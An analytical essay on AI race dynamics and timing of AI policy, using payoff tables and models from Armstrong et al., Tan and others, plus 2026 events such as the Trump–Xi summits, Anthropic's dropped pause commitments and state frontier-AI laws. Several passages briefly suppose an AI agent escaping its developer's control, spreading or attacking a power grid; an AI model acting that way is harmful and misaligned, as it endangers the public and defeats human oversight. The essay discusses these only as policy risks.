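Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the case for racing, but first they present it as a game between the United States and China, each of which can hold back or race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and higher numbers are better.

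| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Promises to hold back help very little, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

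The table leaves out any danger that the two sides share. Suppose racing makes a disaster such as losing control of an AI more likely, and the disaster would hurt both sides equally. For illustration, each side might lose 1.5 points if only one races and 2.5 points if both do.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| United States races | 2.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

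Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, since it yields 3 and racing yields 2.5. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, since it yields −0.5 and holding back yields −1.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore each last once both sides expect it. This game is called a trust dilemma, and the urgent task is for each side to convince the other that it will hold back.

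Holding back is the better choice for the United States if the probability that China also holds back, *p*, is above two thirds. The expected payoff is 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) from holding back and 2.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) from racing. A government that thought Chinese restraint was only slightly more likely than not would therefore still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reach a trust dilemma, but by a different route. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because coming first may not bring domination. They raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has its own benefits. Taken literally, these numbers would make holding back worthwhile once *p* passed one third. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers, and the threshold depends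 on the exact values.

In these games, the total danger matters less than how much each racer adds to it. In the first table, racing against a restrained rival gains 1 point, so restraint makes sense only if the first racer adds more than 1 point of danger. Joining a rival who is already racing gains 2 points, so holding back is better only if the second racer adds more than 2 points of danger. If the second racer adds no danger, joining is always better, even if the total danger is 1,000 points.

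### How much safety competitors give up

Real competitors can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how careful they would be. Their model has four parts:

1. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI.
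3. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

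If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to ruin a victory it would have had anyway. With two teams, it would have won half the time, so it has a lot to lose. With five, it would probably have lost anyway, and cutting corners costs it less.

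With *μ* at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Whose skill the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

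There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. With *μ* at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if every team's skill is public than if each team knows only its own.

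The exact percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity between AI companies. Safety is also only a handicap in the model, whereas a real company can lose customers if its AI misbehaves. But the finding about close races is relevant in 2026, when the leading American companies release comparable models within weeks of each other. A law that bound all of them equally would remove much of the pressure they put on one another to cut corners, even if China ignored it.

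### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to building AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it first. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability *π*, and a disaster costs each player *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

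going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

going second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose that the AI has an even chance of being safe and that deployment costs 1. Each player then wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 2. But if a disaster costs 10, going first has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 12. For a prize of 5, the expected payoff is −3.5 for going first and −5 for going second, so a rational player deploys an AI that it expects to make it worse off. Tan calls the range of prizes from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 100, the region stretches from 2 to 102.

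Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's AI race because a country that doesn't strike first can hope that nobody will strike at all. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody because somebody will deploy anyway.

Tan's conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Tan compares going first with going second, but if neither player deployed, both would get about zero, which is far better than −3.5 or −5. A 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon includes joint restraint. As Tan describes it, they found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. That agrees with the second payoff table, where the first racer adds 1.5 points of danger to gain 1. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because the RAND model describes players who have not yet decided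 whether to race, while Tan's describes players whose rival is already racing.

Armstrong and colleagues get yet another result because each team in their model controls how safe its own AI is. A team that takes more care makes a disaster less likely if it wins, so it has a reason to be cautious. In Tan's basic model, the AI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it.

The models therefore differ mainly on whether one player's restraint makes a disaster less likely. It does if the rival would also hold back, or would at least take longer and use the time for testing, but not if the rival is about to deploy the same AI regardless. Tan's assumption seems to describe American companies a few weeks apart reasonably well. It fits the two governments less well, since there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI at all.

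### The case for speeding up

The rival may also be less careful. If a player thinks that its own AI would be safe with probability *π*₁ and its rival's with probability *π*₂, the advantage of going first becomes

*π*₁*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂).

A larger potential disaster now gives a player that thinks itself more careful a reason to go faster. If it has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival has a 50% chance, with a deployment cost of 1 and a disaster cost of 10, it would rather go first even if the prize is almost nothing. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium" and suggests that it describes Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have each justified competing partly by saying that a better developer needs to be in front.

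Some company heads argue that they should win the race because they are more careful than their rivals. This argument is logically sound if they really are more careful, but it is also very convenient for them. Rivals can all believe it about themselves, although they can't all be right. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks a rival is more careful has a reason to let that rival win, yet company heads rarely draw this conclusion.

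Aschenbrenner's version of the argument is that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A country a year ahead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, but a country a week ahead couldn't. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within the present American lead.

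Speeding up could also help safety research, for two reasons that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give in their account of the case for racing. Researchers need powerful models to study, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a stronger one. Powerful models may also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind hopes that AI will help people oversee more capable AI. If safety depends on having advanced models, slowing all AI development would slow safety research too. And if AGI can cure diseases, each year of delay means more people die from them.

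### How racing can defeat its purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers also need time to study each model. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn about each model before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its automated researcher, and it reportedly never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

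Much safety research also assumes that somebody can stop the release of an unsafe model. Companies test models for dangerous abilities and hidden goals so that they can delay a release if they find any. A company gains little from these tests if it will release the model regardless of the results.

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because safety researchers benefit from advanced models and from having several years to study them. This favours slowing down once models are capable enough to learn from, as Amodei now proposes, rather than moving as fast as possible through every later generation.

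A lead also helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which they say has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They think Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to persuade or force Beijing to accept American safety rules. An American monopoly could tempt a would-be dictator at home, too. (Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent.)

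The most important objection is that racing changes what the other side does. A Chinese official who sees an American crash programme may conclude that AGI brings domination, or that the Americans will never agree to restraint. Either belief would give China a reason to start racing, which could lower each country's payoff in the second table from 3 points to −0.5.

No one has a good measure of how strongly China would react to an American push for AGI. The Soviets would probably have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did. But the risk of provoking a race is greatest when the rival hasn't committed to racing, which seems to be China's position on AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and they take no position on what to do if one were.

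Winning the race also doesn't protect the winner from every danger. A rival might attack to stop the leader from getting AGI, and a perfectly obedient AI could still obey a tyrant. Alignment research solves neither problem. Treaties and laws might, but negotiators and legislatures can't speed up just because AI development does.

#### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Some opponents of racing would rely on threats rather than trust. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each great power should be ready to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, which would result in what they call "mutually assured AI malfunction". In the payoff tables, such a threat makes racing less attractive by lowering the racer's chance of finishing.

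Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that threatening to attack rivals' AI projects might gain time, but they doubt that this deterrence would last. As AI companies improve their security, cyberattacks may stop working, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. One country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was inside. The threat also works only if everyone concerned knows about it and believes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether such deterrence would be better or worse than a race.

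### The Trump–Xi summits

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and in Shenzhen on November 19. In Washington they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

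The main result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was an agreement, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in an interview, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

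Neither summit limited how fast anyone may develop AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's position is encouraging, but it is an easy one for the country that is behind to take. China could catch up if those ahead slowed down and it did not. A strict freeze on both sides would keep China in second place, and Xi's general support for coordination doesn't show whether he would accept that.

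These agreements can't show whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. An incident channel doesn't slow either side down, so even countries determined to race would want one to avoid an accidental war. The channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might stop the Chinese government from treating the attack as an act of war.

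The promise about military decisions is harder to rely on. A human can be "involved" by approving a list of targets without time to check it, and outsiders can't easily see how much thought went into the approval. It would be better evidence of a trust dilemma if one side took a step that set back its own work, such as delaying a large training run, and the other side could check this and then did the same. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss such a step when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

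### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

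That is the saviour premium, and it also fits both payoff tables, since racing is the best reply to a racing rival in each. The change shows that a voluntary promise may mean little once it becomes hard to keep, even when it comes from a company that talks about safety more than most. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision.

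Amodei's later proposal for a slowdown depends on other companies and governments joining in. A player in a trust dilemma would refuse to stop alone but offer to stop together. So would a company that wanted to look responsible and expected the others to refuse. Accepting outside evaluators before rivals do would be better evidence of sincerity than writing another essay.

The events of 2026 also partly test Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, won't slow a race. The July attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind about a slowdown, so the claim looks too strong. OpenAI's pause in training is weaker evidence against it, because the pause came after Florida had gone to court, and Tan allows for this exception. A lawsuit falls on one company, so unlike a shared disaster, it can affect that company's choice between racing and slowing down.

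Tan would make such costs routine by requiring developers to deposit money that they lose if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region entirely would take a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, which nobody could pay, though Tan argues that smaller deposits would still help. The alternative is to share the winnings. With a 50% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 1 and a disaster cost of 10, the loser would have to receive about 45% of them. It is hard to imagine a country that expects to dominate the world agreeing to that, or a rival believing that it would pay.

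### Checking that the other side has slowed down

Each side could find assurance easier if it could check what the other was doing. Verification doesn't have to be perfect to help. In the second payoff table, the United States needs to be more than two thirds sure that China is holding back. Suppose that it starts at 50% and that inspectors would catch a secret project 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that China is holding back rises to

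0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%,

which is enough. Inspectors who caught only 40% of secret projects would raise it to about 63%, which isn't. If the United States started out at only 30%, they would need to catch nearly four fifths of them. So countries that distrust each other most need the strictest inspections, and are probably the least willing to allow them.

Inspectors can easily find large data centres, but they can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing. An agreement could require built-in devices that record how the chips are used, or let independent auditors test new models. But inspectors might learn trade or military secrets, so engineers would have to design checks that reveal little beyond whether a country is keeping its promises.

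That would also help with the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified. In their model, teams take more risks when they know how skilled their rivals are. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had started a forbidden training run without publishing how good each country's models were.

Better training methods will make verification harder over time. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. A slowdown that relies on counting chips would last only if governments kept lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites.

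Even an agreement that both sides had kept for years could fail once one of them was close to AGI. Tan points out that reliable monitoring would let a leader take its time while its rival was far behind. But if monitoring showed that one country was about to deploy AGI, the other might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Negotiators could reduce this danger by setting the limit well below the level at which an AI becomes decisive. A country that broke the agreement would then still need many months to reach that level, giving the other side time to respond without deploying anything unsafe.

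## When acting now is better than waiting

Premise 5 of the urgency argument, that the proposed action works only if it begins now, depends on what would change during a delay. Waiting a year might show that the danger was imaginary or that a cheaper remedy would work, but by then it might also be too late for any remedy to work.

### What waiting is worth

Economists studied this problem for wild land, which is very hard to restore once somebody has built on it. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year. With a dam, the valley will certainly be worth 12. Without one, it will be worth either 0 or 20, with even odds, and the government will know which by next year. A government that decides today compares 12 with an average of 10 and builds the dam. A government that waits gets 12 half the time and 20 half the time, or 16 on average. The extra 4 is the *option value of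 waiting*, the gain from delaying a costly or irreversible choice until more information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) was one of the first papers to describe it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later found a similar value in a company's freedom to postpone building a factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proved that the two values are mathematically the same. Neither depends on a dislike of risk. Waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. A government therefore gains nothing by waiting if useful evidence won't arrive or will arrive too late.

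Waiting is also less attractive when the damage is permanent. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company can't get back the money it spends on filters, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. AI policy has the same conflict, because a halt would delay benefits past some people's lifetimes, while a stolen model may be impossible to recover.

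In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, the government can't recover the cost of its policy, and the harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. The government should act only when the harm reaches

*γ*/(*γ* − 1)

times the level at which the policy would ordinarily pay for itself. Here *γ* is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the harm becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4%, no overall trend and typical yearly changes of 20%, *γ* is 2, so the government should wait until the expected benefits are twice the costs. But pollution in this model does its damage gradually, and a year's delay means only one more year of pollution. A delay could cost far more if the danger might arrive all at once.

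### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related problem in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation* (2012) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive and slow. Governments could have restricted large language models fairly easily in 2019, when few companies made them and hardly anyone depended on them, but they had little idea what the models would be able to do. In 2026 they know much more, but restricting the models would be harder because companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and nearly half of American workers use it.

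The dilemma has proved less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that regulators often start late and then catch up. For example, manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made them build cleaner ones. Catching up late counts as a success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible.

Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly, yet the article judges the industry's safety record in the United States to be very good. Engineers built several layers of protection into a small number of plants, and competent organisations ran them. The article finds that governments have more trouble with technologies that have broad, poorly defined abilities. Frontier AI resembles both cases, since only a few companies can train the best models, but people can use them for almost anything.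 Governments will therefore probably find it easier to supervise training than to control every use.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* adds that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to choose technologies that can tolerate mistakes. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few enormous plants.

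### A worked decision

Suppose a safety measure costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 20. The danger is real with probability *p*. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, the measure will come too late with probability *d*.

Acting now costs 2 in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, waiting costs 20 with probability *d* and 2 otherwise. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

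*p*(20*d* + 2(1 − *d*)) = *p*(2 + 18*d*),

and acting now is better whenever 2 is less than *p*(2 + 18*d*). If *p* is 0.2, that requires *d* to be above about 0.44. If *p* is 0.5, it requires only about 0.11.

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation compares acting now with never acting, and favours this measure whenever *p* is above 10%. At 20% the measure is clearly worth having, but the government should still wait if it has a good chance of acting in time later.

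The table gives the value that *d* must exceed for acting now to be better than waiting. It also includes two variations. In one, the measure does lasting harm worth 3 whenever the government uses it. In the other, the government gets back 1.5 of the 2 it spent if the danger proves imaginary.

| Probability that the danger is real | Basic measure | With lasting harm | Mostly recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
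| 10% | Never worth acting now | Never worth acting now | 25% |
| 20% | 44% | Never worth acting now | 11% |
| 30% | 26% | 78% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 3% |

At 20%, the harmful measure does 5 units of damage in total, while the danger would do only 4 on average if nobody did anything, so no deadline could justify acting before the evidence arrives. If most of the measure's damage can be undone, even an 11% chance of being too late is enough to justify acting early. Making a measure easy to reverse can therefore matter as much as making it less damaging.

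The regulation of nuclear power is a precaution that may have done lasting harm. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), it made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people early. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. But some of the same regulation presumably contributed to nuclear power's good safety record, so it would be a mistake to blame all of those deaths on useless rules.

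### Lead times and deadlines

In the worked example, *d* depends on how much warning the government gets between clear evidence and the disaster. If a measure's lead time is longer than the warning, it comes too late. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be anything from zero to four years. A measure with a three-month lead time would come too late about 6% of the time, an 18-month measure about 38%, and a three-year measure 75%. If the danger is 20% likely, only the three-year measure passes the 44% threshold for starting before the evidence arrives.

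A government that can't count on a warning can work backwards from a forecast:

latest starting date = date by which the chance of arrival reaches the tolerated level − lead time.

Ege Erdil forecasts about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert by the end of 2028. A government that accepted this forecast, and would tolerate a 20% chance of being unprepared, would need its safeguards working by then. It would have to start an 18-month measure by mid-2027 and should have started a three-year measure by the end of 2025. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, so a government that cared only about that outcome, and would tolerate a 50% chance of being unprepared, could wait until about 2037 to start the three-year measure. People who accept the same forecasts can therefore disagree by more than a decade about when to start.

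The formula leaves out the measure's expense and other drawbacks, so it isn't enough to determine whether the measure is worthwhile. A measure can also be useful after the deadline has passed. A safeguard ready in 2030 would still help if the dangerous AI arrived in 2031.

#### How long recent AI laws have taken

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety and transparency rules for developers of frontier models, in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, about 18 months after the legislature passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original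 bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes brought the act closer to California's law.

California's law took effect only three months after the governor signed it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in the summer of 2024, about 16 months before the later law took effect. The governor vetoed that bill.

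Illinois went further than either state by requiring large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators moved a starting date from 2027 to 2028 during debate. This was apparently the audit date, since most of the law takes effect in 2027. The extra time is useful because auditors will have to meet detailed requirements on competence and conflicts of interest.

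The Illinois audits would start a year before the Erdil-based deadline. But these lead times leave out the months or years it takes to write and pass a bill. If Congress started in January 2027 on a law that took three years to pass and put into practice, the law would be working in January 2030. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by then.

#### Laws that came too early

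A law can also come too early. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They make a similar criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill was vetoed, DeepSeek released R1, whose base model's final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

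SB 1047 would have missed DeepSeek's model but still covered the leading American developers, since Sarma and colleagues put the cost of frontier training runs at between $100 million and $1 billion in early 2026. A better law could let an agency update the definition of a covered model as training costs fall. Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event happens, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test. Legislators could then do the slow work of drafting rules in advance without imposing the full cost immediately.

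### Which policies depend on the date

Many people say that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in their review for RAND. A country unprepared in the early 2030s could face dangerous AI without safeguards, while one that prepared in the 2020s for AI that didn't arrive until 2050 would still have useful experts, testing methods and monitoring systems.

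But premature rules can also do a lot of damage. They can favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, discourage open-weight models and stop defenders from using AI. This damage is easy to underestimate, since nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. The argument can also justify almost any precaution. If the loss in the worked example were 2,000 instead of 20, a government that thought the danger 20% likely should act now even if waiting had only a 0.4% chance of making it too late.

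Winter and Bullock come close to making that argument. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on their ability to regulate AI, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. They apply this reasoning only to public spending and remain wary of burdensome rules, which makes it much less dangerous than using it to justify precautions in general. But governments have a limited number of skilled staff, and a team preparing for one unlikely disaster can't prepare for another.

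Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise, independent testing and forums for international cooperation. They recommend different timing for different policies:

- Governments should base security policy on what models have shown they can do, before anyone sells them, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
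- Support for research, training and infrastructure should continue whatever the latest forecast is, because stopping and starting wastes money.
- Help for workers can depend on actual job losses and wages, but governments have to build the system for paying it beforehand, which takes years.

#### Triggers for thinking again

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose events that would make them reconsider their assumptions. They suggest two: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

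The software trigger could come soon. If the best models' time horizon has doubled every four months since the end of 2025, it is now about 40 hours, or one working week, and will reach two weeks in spring 2027. A test that required more than a 50% success rate would take longer to pass. Even so, the trigger could easily come before the first Illinois audit.

These triggers are meant to prompt a review, not an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. People are also likely to disagree about whether a model has met the test. But a review with no prepared response could just lead to another review. A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what each trigger would require it to consider, who would decide and how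 quickly. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many of the preparations they propose won't be ready if AGI comes in the next few years, so governments should start immediately with whatever they can finish fastest.

### Emergency measures or resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against what they call extraordinary government intervention in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it is taken before any harm has appeared, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

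Some people think restricting access to AI would be extremely burdensome. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. AI developers need no comparable material, and rivals can match a new model within months. To keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

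Such a system would also be brittle, because it relies on a single barrier. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier could fail suddenly and leave society with few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb and recover from harm. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, got better at distributing fixes and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers.

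Kapoor and Narayanan also give a good example of a restriction that did harm. The U.S. government once limited exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Early restrictions on AI could likewise block defences that nobody has thought of yet. But their argument doesn't rule out every limit. They call chip export controls a modest measure and accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

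Chinese companies do face some physical barrier, since they have had trouble getting enough advanced chips. Chip controls may therefore delay the next dangerous model, but they can't stop people from copying open-weight models that have already been released.

Resilience also takes a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs new laws, public money, early warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and that the U.S. government isn't good at any of this. Schools, hospitals and small agencies would have to improve their defences. If restrictions gain only a few months and these defences take years, governments need to start building them before they know which attack is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan's case against emergency measures is therefore also a case for building resilience now.

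Some harms are also too large or sudden for a society to recover from. Better hospitals would save lives in an epidemic, but they couldn't reverse the deaths that had already happened. The essay is mainly about criminals and hostile states misusing AI. Better computer security would also make it harder for an AI that had escaped its owner's control to spread, but this is less reassuring if the AI is better at finding flaws than the defenders are. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm objects that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience. He would put more effort into limiting the power of the few companies that profit from AI.

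Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed preparation for superintelligence would be premature. In a passage Ohm quotes, they compare it to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the industrial revolution. This is a reasonable objection to writing detailed rules for a machine nobody has built. It is a much weaker objection to training government experts or protecting models from theft, which would help with AI that already exists.

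### Comparing the actions

The lead times below come from the laws and events discussed so far where possible. The others are rough judgements.

| Action | Main cost | If it proves unnecessary | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Easy to repeal | 3 to 18 months for recent state laws |
| Independent testing | Fees, access to secret models | Easy to stop, and the expertise remains | About 18 months for the Illinois audits |
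| Laboratory security | Money, less convenient research | Still prevents ordinary theft | Months for simple steps, probably years to stop a hostile state |
| Biological and cyber defences | Public money, work by many agencies | Still useful against other attacks | Months to years |
| Treaty | Inspections, less freedom to develop AI | Countries can leave, but can't recover revealed secrets | Probably years |
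| Halt | Delayed benefits, perhaps a lost lead | Development can restart, but the lost time is gone | Days for one company, probably years worldwide |
| Crash programme to win | Enormous spending, less time for safety | Rivals may keep racing after it ends | Years (the Manhattan Project took almost four) |

Incident reporting takes so little work that it is justified even if the danger is unlikely. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A measure that is easy to reverse can disappear before anybody needs it, which is an argument for putting it into law.

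Independent testing costs more, but not much for companies of this size. Illinois requires audits only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum fine, for a repeated violation, is $3 million. OpenAI currently earns that in about half an hour, so the fines alone are unlikely to change a large company's behaviour. Testers also need expertise. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, although far more frontier AI companies are American.

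The case for improving laboratory security early is unusually strong because nobody can undo the theft of a model. Security also helps people who otherwise want opposite things. A country that wants to keep its lead has to stop rivals from stealing its models, and a company that agrees to pause gains little safety if somebody else can steal its model and continue. The strictest security would slow research, so companies have a reason to put it off.

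Biological and cyber defences are also useful whatever happens with AGI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. Many organisations have to adopt these defences, so they take longer to put in place than a reporting rule. By the 44% threshold in the worked example, that delay is a reason to start before there is clear evidence of an attack.

#### Treaties and halts

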